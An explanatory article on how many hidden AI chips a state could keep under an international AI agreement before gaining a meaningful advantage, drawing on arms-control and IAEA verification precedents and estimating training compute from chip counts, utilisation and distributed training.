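# How Much Covert Compute a State Would Need to Gain a Meaningful Advantage by Cheating on an AI Agreement

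## The question and the units it is asked in

Covert compute is AI chips, or time on them, that one party to an international agreement keeps or uses without the other parties' knowledge. AI chips are processors designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that systems such as chatbots require. Researchers have proposed agreements that would restrain advanced AI by limiting what states do with these chips, but inspectors would probably miss some chips. How good the inspections must be depends on how many chips can safely go undetected.

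Suppose two rival states agree to cap the training of AI systems. Both declare their chips and admit inspectors, but one hides 100,000 chips. Would those chips give it a meaningful advantage? They would cost $3.4 billion at the $34,000 launch price that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives for Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They would draw about 100 megawatts, based on the figure of 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses for facilities of this type.

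How much the hidden stock matters to AI development depends heavily on the date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists a site of 100,000 H100s as the largest AI data centre in September 2024, and finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI ran all its research and public services on the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. Two years later it used about 1.7 million. The hidden stock therefore roughly equals all the compute a leading company used in 2023, but only about 6% of what the same company used in 2025. It would give the cheating state a serious programme if the agreement holds everyone near the 2023 level, but may give it very little if lawful development has moved on.

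### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In the main stage, called pre-training, a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This is repeated over trillions of fragments. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of weights and the length of the text, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips joined by fast connections.

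Post-training is further training of an existing model. Developers show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a good score. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes post-training as far less compute-intensive than pre-training. That assumption is less safe than it was. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expected leading companies to shift compute from pre-training to post-training and producing artificial training data.

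Running the finished model is called inference. One request uses very little compute compared with training, but each copy of the model needs chips for as long as it runs, and a widely used system can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute for inference than for training. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development.

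Research and development also includes experiments, as well as training the final model. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A state with just enough hidden chips for one large training run might not have enough for the experiments needed to do that run well. It has to divide the compute from the 100,000 chips between experiments, training and use.

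### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likens total training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. A single H100 chip running at a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second would need almost 16,000 years to complete that run.

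There is no agreed rule for what goes into the total. Published estimates usually count only the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and post-training, whereas the European Union's AI Act counts all the compute used to enhance a model before its release. A treaty cap that counted only pre-training would leave a state free to use as much compute as it liked to improve a model it already had.

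Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents rather than in number of chips, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Other analysts use a different number format, which seldom changes the ratios much. The 100,000 chips in the opening case are H100-equivalents on Epoch's measure. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on that measure, so about 43,000 TPUv7s would provide the same compute.

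The conversion to H100-equivalents uses chips' rated specifications. It is less accurate for inference than for training, because running a model depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A hidden stock of recent chips could therefore run more copies of a model than its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

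Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain from improved algorithms since some reference date. An inspector who could see only the chips would miss this gain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites an older estimate that improvements in language-model algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three years newer than the reference date has an effective compute of 1.6×10^26 FLOP, sixteen times the physical figure.

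The frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, whoever holds them. In November 2026, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If a state cheats on an agreement, the frontier could be a system that only its government knows about.

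The hidden share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that is unmonitored. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, which makes 100,000 hidden chips a share of at most 0.7%. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a later Epoch AI count of about 12 million H100-equivalents in the largest data centres, some 27% of all deployed AI compute. That implies a world total near 44 million, which would make the same 100,000 chips a share of about 0.2%, but this total is rough because the count includes sites still under construction.

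A small share of the world's compute can be a large share of one country's. According to *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A state with a tenth of the world's compute would have to hide about 7% of its own to hide 0.7% of the world's.

### Three kinds of agreement

The strictest proposals are for a halt. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the parties would gather their AI chips into monitored data centres, use them only for permitted work, and ban some AI research. They think gathering most of the chips is feasible, but that it would be a significant challenge to give each side justified confidence that the other has no secret project on undeclared chips. Under a halt, the frontier stays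 fixed for everyone who complies, while hidden chips keep accumulating FLOP and any leak or discovery of better algorithms reduces the amount needed to pass it. A stock of chips too small to pass the frontier in one year might do so in five.

A capability ceiling that rises on a schedule would let development continue at an agreed pace. Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major developers asked for something similar in July 2026, when they called on the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. A state that cheats under such a ceiling gains time, because it reaches next year's permitted level this year. The value of that lead depends on how long its rival's lawful systems take to catch up and what the state can do in the meantime. A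 fixed stock of hidden compute also matters less as the schedule allows everyone else to use more.

Other proposals leave chips and training lawful but forbid certain uses or require certain tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule that developers must test future frontier models for how far they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. Breaking such a rule may take very little compute, because it can consist of running an existing model for a forbidden purpose. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so many violations would fall below that scale. Rules on weapons are harder still. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect detailed regulation of mobile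 AI-enabled devices in such sensitive domains to face severe political obstacles.

The same 100,000 chips could thus be alarming under a halt, a modest head start under a cap that rises over time, and far more than a violator needs under an agreement that restricts how chips are used. Even numerical limits differ widely. The strict training caps in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

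As of December 2026, no agreement of any of these kinds is in force. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding comes closest to a rule about uses, but Bessent's account mentions no inspections or limits on chips or training. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, treats verification as something to prepare for more capable systems and says that its mechanisms need further research and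 testing.

### Where covert compute could come from

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of verification into keeping monitored chips from being misused, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. A failure at any of these tasks leaves a state with compute that the other parties do not know about. The possible sources are:

- **Diverted declared chips:** a state enters chips in the monitored stock and later removes some of them.
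- **Smuggled chips:** a state imports chips that appear in no register, as buyers in China did on a large scale under US export controls, with a median estimate from Epoch AI of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.
- **Undeclared use of monitored chips:** the chips stay where inspectors counted them, but some of their working time goes to a forbidden task.
- **Older or general-purpose hardware:** a state uses processors outside the agreement's definition of an AI chip, such as consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.
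- **Scattered small sites:** several facilities train one model together, each with perhaps 5,000 chips in the example of Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Some of these sources are more useful to a cheating state than others. A state can run an undeclared chip all day, but it can covertly use a monitored chip only for the hours missing from the chip's usage records. Old chips, or chips spread across distant sites, may deliver much less training than their nominal speed implies. The number of hidden chips therefore does not by itself determine how much a state has gained.

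### From chips to strategic effect

To judge the state with 100,000 hidden chips, its rival first has to estimate how many chips could stay hidden. It can then work out how much training compute they provide from their speed, how long they run and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Next it has to estimate what capability that compute could produce, how far that capability would be behind or ahead of the frontier, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed. A secret programme also needs experiments, skilled people, data, and enough chips left over to run whatever it has trained. Finally, the rival has to estimate whether the resulting capability would change the strategic position of the two states before the honest one could respond, which is partly a political judgement.

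Errors along this chain multiply. If three estimates could each be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of eight, and a calculated danger level of 100,000 chips might really lie anywhere from 12,500 to 800,000. Designers of an inspection system work backward along the chain, from the strategic change that the parties could not tolerate to the smallest hidden stock that could cause it. Inspectors must be able to find a stock of that size.

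## Arms-control practice on how large a violation must be to matter

Governments have had to decide before how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required them to destroy all their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Critics in the US Senate objected that the Soviets might keep some back. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that Jesse Helms cited intelligence data suggesting that the Soviets could have up to 300 medium-range missiles beyond the 650 they admitted to. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms-control adviser, told the senators that no verification regime could guarantee that inspectors would find every missile, and he defended the treaty by a different standard.

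### Size, detection time and response time

Nitze defined verification as effective if a state can detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond, and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (Senate INF hearings, quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration had adopted "effective" verification as a stricter test than the "adequate" verification of the 1970s. The Arms Control Association still described the purpose of verification in similar terms in 2010.

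The standard has three variables: how large a breach must be to change the military position, how long the other side takes to detect it (detection time), and how long the other side then needs to cancel its effect (response time). A breach is tolerable if detection time and response time add up to less than the time the cheater needs to turn it into an advantage. For example, if a hidden force would take two years to become useful and the other side would need eighteen months to deploy a counter, inspectors have six months to find the force.

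Nitze thought a few hidden missiles would never become useful. In a December 1987 speech, reprinted in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he argued that the Soviets could not test such missiles, train troops to operate them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. He added in his Senate testimony that a covert force would become steadily less reliable. On this argument, a few hidden missiles would violate the treaty but pose little threat.

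How large a violation must be to matter also depends on how many weapons the agreement allows each side. The 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to an argument published in The Moscow Times (2010), even if one side broke out of the treaty and deployed hundreds more, both would still have forces able to survive an attack and retaliate, so the cheating would bring no strategic advantage. A single hidden bomb would matter far more to a state that otherwise had no nuclear weapons.

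In practice, officials seldom worked out how large a violation had to be to matter. When the Senate approved the START I treaty in 1992, it required the president to report on how the military significance of Soviet violations of past treaties compared with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister, who was on the Senate committee's staff at the time, complains that the report had 11 pages on violations and little more than one on the comparison, and that its title left out military significance. He considers the six INF violations it listed insignificant and mostly the result of sloppiness. For example, inspectors had found two missiles at a base from which the Soviets should have removed them. The report also listed one probable violation, involving 72 undeclared missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria that the United States learned about only in 1990, equal to about 4% of the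 1,846 missiles the Soviets had destroyed. US officials pressed for the 72 to be destroyed but did not think they justified delaying START.

Two later additions to the standard bear on AI. In 1992 the Secretary of State, James Baker, told the Senate that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they pose no immediate risk. Small breaches can add up, or show an intention to cheat. Critics of New START stressed the ability to respond to violations. Early detection is of little use to a state that can no longer act on it. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* describes the worst case as a treaty that is hard to verify, constrains the honest side heavily, and leaves it with little ability to deny a violator the benefits of cheating.

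### The IAEA's significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has put numbers on the size of a violation and the time to detect it, but its task differs from the one Nitze had in mind. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), an article by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon, distinguishes the IAEA's work of checking that a state's civilian programme stays civilian from the verification of arms limits between states. According to the article, writers on AI often move freely between the two.

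In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. This amount, which allows for manufacturing losses, is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon, assuming it has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the other parts. Conversion times guide the IAEA's timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a diversion. The glossary's 2001 edition gives these goals for states where the IAEA had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear activity.

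| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

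For metal, the target time for detection is longer than the conversion time, so a fully prepared state could have its components about three weeks before the target date. Inspectors also do not aim to be certain of detection within these times. In 2001 they planned their accounting checks for a 90% chance of detection where they wanted a high probability, and 20% where they accepted a low one.

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called the IAEA's threshold quantities technically indefensible. Writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, they asked for an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They argued that weapons could be made with less material, that the relevant knowledge had become public, and that a state might divert material from several places at once, so the threshold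 should be well below one weapon's worth. In their example of a fuel plant, the uncertainty about how much plutonium was stuck in the machinery would pass 1 kg within the first year but take about five years to approach 8 kg. The IAEA would therefore have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out years sooner under the lower threshold.

The IAEA largely did not dispute the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, said it had known for some time that the figures were too high, but that its member states set them. He thought lower figures could easily double the $68 million a year it spent on inspections. In its formal reply, the agency said that repeated reviews had considered the amounts, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspection, and had found too little reason for a change. It added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so they might still detect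 one of 4 kg even though the goal is 8 kg. Outside experts were divided. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium figure lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, thought that announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake", because it was not clear that terrorist groups could make a weapon with so little.

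The IAEA has not changed its significant quantities. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that they are for planning inspections and should not be read as the minimum needed for a bomb. If the IAEA lowered its plutonium figure from 8 kg to the 4 kg that the US Department of Energy uses, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. Moore accepts that the system arguably has a gap if a state can divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the threshold. The 8 kg figure therefore depends on how much inspection governments will fund as well as on what a weapon requires.

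### Three inspections or seven

The number of inspections in a proposed ban on all nuclear tests caused a similar dispute. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviets offered three inspections in August 1960, while the Americans suggested 20. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send spies. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviets said they might agree to two or three.

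Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, emphasises that both numbers were political judgements of how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The record supports this. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, mentioned a fallback of five or six and speculated that internal politics might prevent Khrushchev from going above three. He hoped that a formula based on where Soviet earthquakes were concentrated would resolve the difference.

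In the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the number of inspections, how to conduct them, and the treaty's language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which then became routine, according to the National Security Archive. A ban with only three inspections a year might have missed some underground tests, but the treaty they signed had no inspections and permitted all of them.

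Disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all, as the Stockholm institute SIPRI noted when it presented Allan Krass's book on verification. Hafemeister saw an example in 1987, when US agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded a limit on the size of underground tests. The answer depended on a correction for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites. Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviets of a "likely" violation, and his successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister believes officials politicised the question to relieve pressure for a complete test ban.

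Panda and McKeon warn people working on AI verification against worst-case thinking and planning. They acknowledge that the greater a technology's consequences, the harder it is for governments to set worst cases aside. Fear of a Soviet first strike never quite left American planning, and they see fears of a rogue superintelligence, or of an adversary crossing a key threshold first, playing a similar role in AI.

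Worst-case planning is especially tempting when an estimate has many steps, and taking the pessimistic value at every step could lower the danger level from 100,000 chips to 12,500. The other state may not accept inspections intrusive enough to find so few chips. Insisting on them could then prevent an agreement, leaving no limit on the chips that state holds openly.

### What would count as an advantage in compute

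Proposals for AI agreements have adopted Nitze's standard more readily than they have specified how large a violation must be. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want to detect a breach before a state achieves "any meaningful unauthorized advantage". Daley describes a possible US-China agreement to declare large training runs, in which the parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach. Neither proposal specifies what the cheater must have gained.

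There are at least three tests of whether a hidden programme matters, and they can give very different answers. The first is whether it reaches a capability that is dangerous whatever other states have. The second is whether it puts the cheater ahead of the states that comply. The third is whether it narrows an existing gap, leaving the cheater behind but closer than its rivals believe.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that the leading state's best lawful model took 10^27 FLOP to train and its rival's took 10^25. Both states use the same methods, so compute can stand in for capability. Suppose also that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could guide a small group through making a biological weapon. If the rival cheats, it needs only a tenth of the leader's training compute to reach that level. The leader's better model does not remove the danger, just as a large American arsenal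 does not make another country's first bomb harmless. The IAEA's significant quantity is a test of this kind, because it concerns a first nuclear explosive in a state that has none, regardless of the size of anyone else's arsenal.

A dangerous capability may also be beyond any existing model. If AI that could do AI research without people took 10^28 FLOP to train, the rival would have to pass the frontier to reach it. This is the usual situation under a halt, whose purpose is to stop everyone before that point. A secret model that only matched the lawful ones would break the agreement but would not have the capability the halt was meant to prevent.

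To gain a lead, a cheater must pass the frontier. In cyber operations, a rival with a model only as good as the leader's would tend to find software flaws that the leader could already have found and repaired, while a better model might find flaws that the leader's defenders could not. Defenders often leave known flaws unrepaired, so a weaker model could still do serious damage, but that danger does not come from a lead. How far ahead the cheater must be depends on what a lead is worth. Daley contrasts a small, temporary lead with one large enough to give a durable and decisive advantage. Being ahead for a few months may matter little if leads are usually temporary, but even a narrow lead is significant if a few months can be enough to make it permanent.

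Matching the frontier is enough for a significant violation when the leader's security depends on its rival being behind. If the leader's military plans rely on AI that the rival lacks, a secret model of 10^27 FLOP removes that advantage even if it is no better than the leader's own. Narrowing the gap can also be a significant violation under Nitze's definition, even if the rival remains behind. Suppose the leader agreed to slow development because it thought its rival was two years behind, and it would need eighteen months to respond to a sudden sprint. If hidden compute has already reduced the gap to one year, the leader no longer has time to respond.

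In this example, the smallest training run that matters could be 10^26 FLOP or more than 10^27, depending on the test. Most single technical errors would make less difference than the choice of test, and the parties are unlikely to agree on which test to use. A leading state has reason to count any narrowing of its lead as a significant violation, but its rival may not want to sign an agreement that treats catching up as a threat.

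### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, can stay fixed because the amount needed for a weapon hardly changes. The agency also still uses the uranium figures from its first glossary, published in 1980, according to an article that Moore quotes. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year, so a limit set correctly at signing would soon be too high. The IAEA's members have not agreed to lower the 8 kg figure in the three decades since Cochran and Paine objected to it. Parties to an AI agreement would have to lower their limit repeatedly or write the reductions into the treaty at the start.

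Chips also differ from plutonium in that their output accumulates, so a state with fewer chips can do the same training by running them for longer. If 100,000 chips needed six months for a forbidden run, 50,000 would need about a year. A limit on hidden chips therefore has to specify a period as well as a number. The IAEA has a related problem with what it calls protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts of nuclear material that add up to a significant quantity. It deals with this by checking for losses over a fixed accounting period.

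The IAEA's practice of setting different detection times for different materials might be more useful. Idle chips are somewhat like low-enriched uranium, because a state needs months of further work to get anything dangerous from either. The weights of a finished model are more like plutonium metal, which is close to usable.

Nitze's reasons for tolerating a few hidden missiles are harder to apply to hidden chips. Armies test missiles and train their crews in the open, where satellites can see them, but a developer can test a model in the building where it was trained. Missiles also lose value with age. ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history, records that the treaty provided for 13 years of inspections because experts thought any hidden missiles would be obsolescent by then. Hidden chips age too, but under a halt better algorithms could more than make up for this, so inspections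 would have no obvious end date.

An AI agreement may also leave less room for error than New START, under which the superpowers could tolerate some cheating because each could still retaliate. Daley thinks the comparison with arms control is useful for methods but not for strategy, because an AI race might end in a durable monopoly and so may offer no similar basis for restraint. Responding to a violation could also be harder, because a state can copy a trained model before inspectors arrive and still have it after giving it up, which is impossible with plutonium. Closing the data centre would stop further training but would not remove the model, although the state would still need chips to run it. To deny a cheater the full benefit, inspectors would probably have to find the chips before the training run finished.

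## Calculating training compute from a number of hidden chips

The time inspectors have to find hidden chips depends on how quickly those chips can complete a forbidden training run. A simple formula converts a number of chips into training compute:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds of running

An H100-equivalent has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. Dean assumes 40% utilisation, as does *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), which estimates the largest training run that the US government could organise. On these assumptions, one chip yields about 3.5×10^21 FLOP in 100 days, and 10,000 chips yield about 3.5×10^25 FLOP.

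| H100-equivalents | 100 days at 20% utilisation | 100 days at 40% | One year at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7×10^24 | 3.5×10^24 | 1.3×10^25 |
| 10,000 | 1.7×10^25 | 3.5×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 |
| 100,000 | 1.7×10^26 | 3.5×10^26 | 1.3×10^27 |
| 500,000 | 8.6×10^26 | 1.7×10^27 | 6.3×10^27 |
| 1.5 million | 2.6×10^27 | 5.2×10^27 | 1.9×10^28 |

### What frontier runs have needed

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, December 2026). About 29,000 H100-equivalents could supply 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. These chips would cost roughly $1 billion at the H100's launch price and make up at most 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. The 100,000 hidden chips in the opening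 example could finish a training run of that size in 29 days.

Many of these models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese account of the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that the 10^26 figure includes post-training. However, the figure covers only "most" of the models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in the same discussion that the largest, Fable and Mythos, may have used more. He calculates that if Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP, its training would occupy about 87,000 chips for 100 days. Other developers may also need more compute for the same result. Anthropic cannot see their figures, but it believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

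Anthropic and outside observers had expected larger training runs by now. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes on his blog, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

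Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, which would have required about 145,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. A government that based its limit on Grok 4 would tolerate five times as many hidden chips as one that based it on a Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The lower limit is safer because it reflects what a skilled developer can do. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. In that case, the number of chips needed for a frontier run would stop growing even as models improved.

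### Utilisation in practice

Chips seldom train near their peak speed, because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and the software adds overhead. Utilisation also counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, so a chip can be busy all day and still have low utilisation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), for example, excludes calculations that training programs often make chips repeat to save memory.

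Meta reported 38–43% utilization for its Llama 3.1 models on clusters of H100s, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses to convert FLOP into chip-hours. Some newer runs had lower utilization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports about 21% for the American developer Reflection's training of its Beam model on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% on older A100 chips, with 31% in the best stretches.

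A model's design also affects utilisation. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for each token. This saves arithmetic but usually makes the chips exchange more data. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports four test runs of such models, the least efficient of which achieved 69% of the best run's utilisation. A secret programme whose engineers have little experience of large runs might achieve no more than 20% utilisation. It would then need about 58,000 chips, instead of 29,000, to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

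### Number formats

The peak speed of 10^15 operations per second applies to 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which developers can use for much of training. Berg and Ho therefore doubled their total. They estimated that the United States could assemble 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. With the doubling, the formula gives 1.9×10^29 FLOP over 100 days, close to the 2×10^29 FLOP run they considered possible. With 8-bit numbers, about 14,500 chips could supply 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

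Reported utilisation is hard to interpret without knowing which peak the developer used. An output of 21% of the 8-bit peak is 42% of the 16-bit peak. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) covers 711 hours of training on 6,144 chips, during which the run switched between mixed formats and 16-bit numbers alone. The chips' output stayed roughly constant, but reported utilisation was higher in 16-bit mode because it was calculated against a lower peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tests training with 4-bit numbers but still measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so the result can exceed 100%.

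Number formats also affect the count of H100-equivalents. Nesov puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed, rather than the usual two. Inspectors who used 16-bit speed to convert hidden Rubin chips to H100-equivalents would underestimate the chips' capacity for 8-bit training by more than half.

### Failures and older chips

The formula assumes that the chips run without interruption. In a large cluster, a chip or cable often fails, and the developer has to restart training from the last saved copy of the model. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* accounts for these interruptions by dividing the FLOP a model requires by utilisation and by the share of time training runs properly. For Beam, the warm-up after restarts reduced utilisation from 21% to 18%, a loss of about one seventh.

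Losses can be much worse for a team that is still learning. When Meta trained its OPT model, it could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two, according to a logbook cited in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). A covert programme may also find it harder to get replacement parts.

Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for the lower rated speed of older chips, but not for the difficulty of running more of them. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, so replacing 29,000 H100s would take more than 90,000 A100s, with correspondingly more connections and breakdowns. Mixing chip types causes a further loss, because in ordinary training every chip must finish its share of a step before the next step begins. The fast chips therefore wait for the slow ones unless engineers divide the work according to each chip's speed.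 No one has published measurements of a large run on a badly mixed stock of chips, so any estimate of this loss is a guess.

### Chips at separate sites

Developers already routinely divide training runs between a few large data centres. They trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, two of the largest models of 2025, across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Training over ordinary internet connections is harder, because chips normally exchange large amounts of data after every step. Low-communication methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then send the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed.

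*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind up to March 2026. Volunteers, most of them contributing a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model of 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion fragments of text. The sites exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two earlier models trained over the internet and two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres.

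The FLOP figures below come from a standard rule of about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. The scores are percentages of correct answers on tests of science (ARC-Challenge), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) and academic knowledge (MMLU).

| Model | Trained over | Training FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8×10^23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
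| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 5.5×10^23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4×10^23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 2.9×10^23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0×10^22 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |

One way to allow for slow links is to divide the FLOP total by a penalty factor. Covenant-72B roughly matched the two data-centre models with somewhat less compute, which taken at face value implies a factor of about one. But Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in data, training recipe and amount of text. Covenant-72B had newer training data than LLaMA-2, which dates from 2023. If better methods and data cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, as Epoch AI estimates, one year of progress could hide a threefold penalty.

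The scores also leave out time lost while sites wait for one another's updates. Covenant-72B had fewer participants than planned for part of the run, so Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen its schedule.

Nobody knows how the penalty changes with scale, and 10^26 FLOP is about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. MIRI, a research institute that advocates a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has built a simulator to study the question. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales that no one has attempted. A factor of one to three is a reasonable working range, but the true penalty for a frontier run could be higher. Inspectors should not count on a higher penalty, because engineers are trying to reduce it and published results have improved quickly.

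### How long a run is worth continuing

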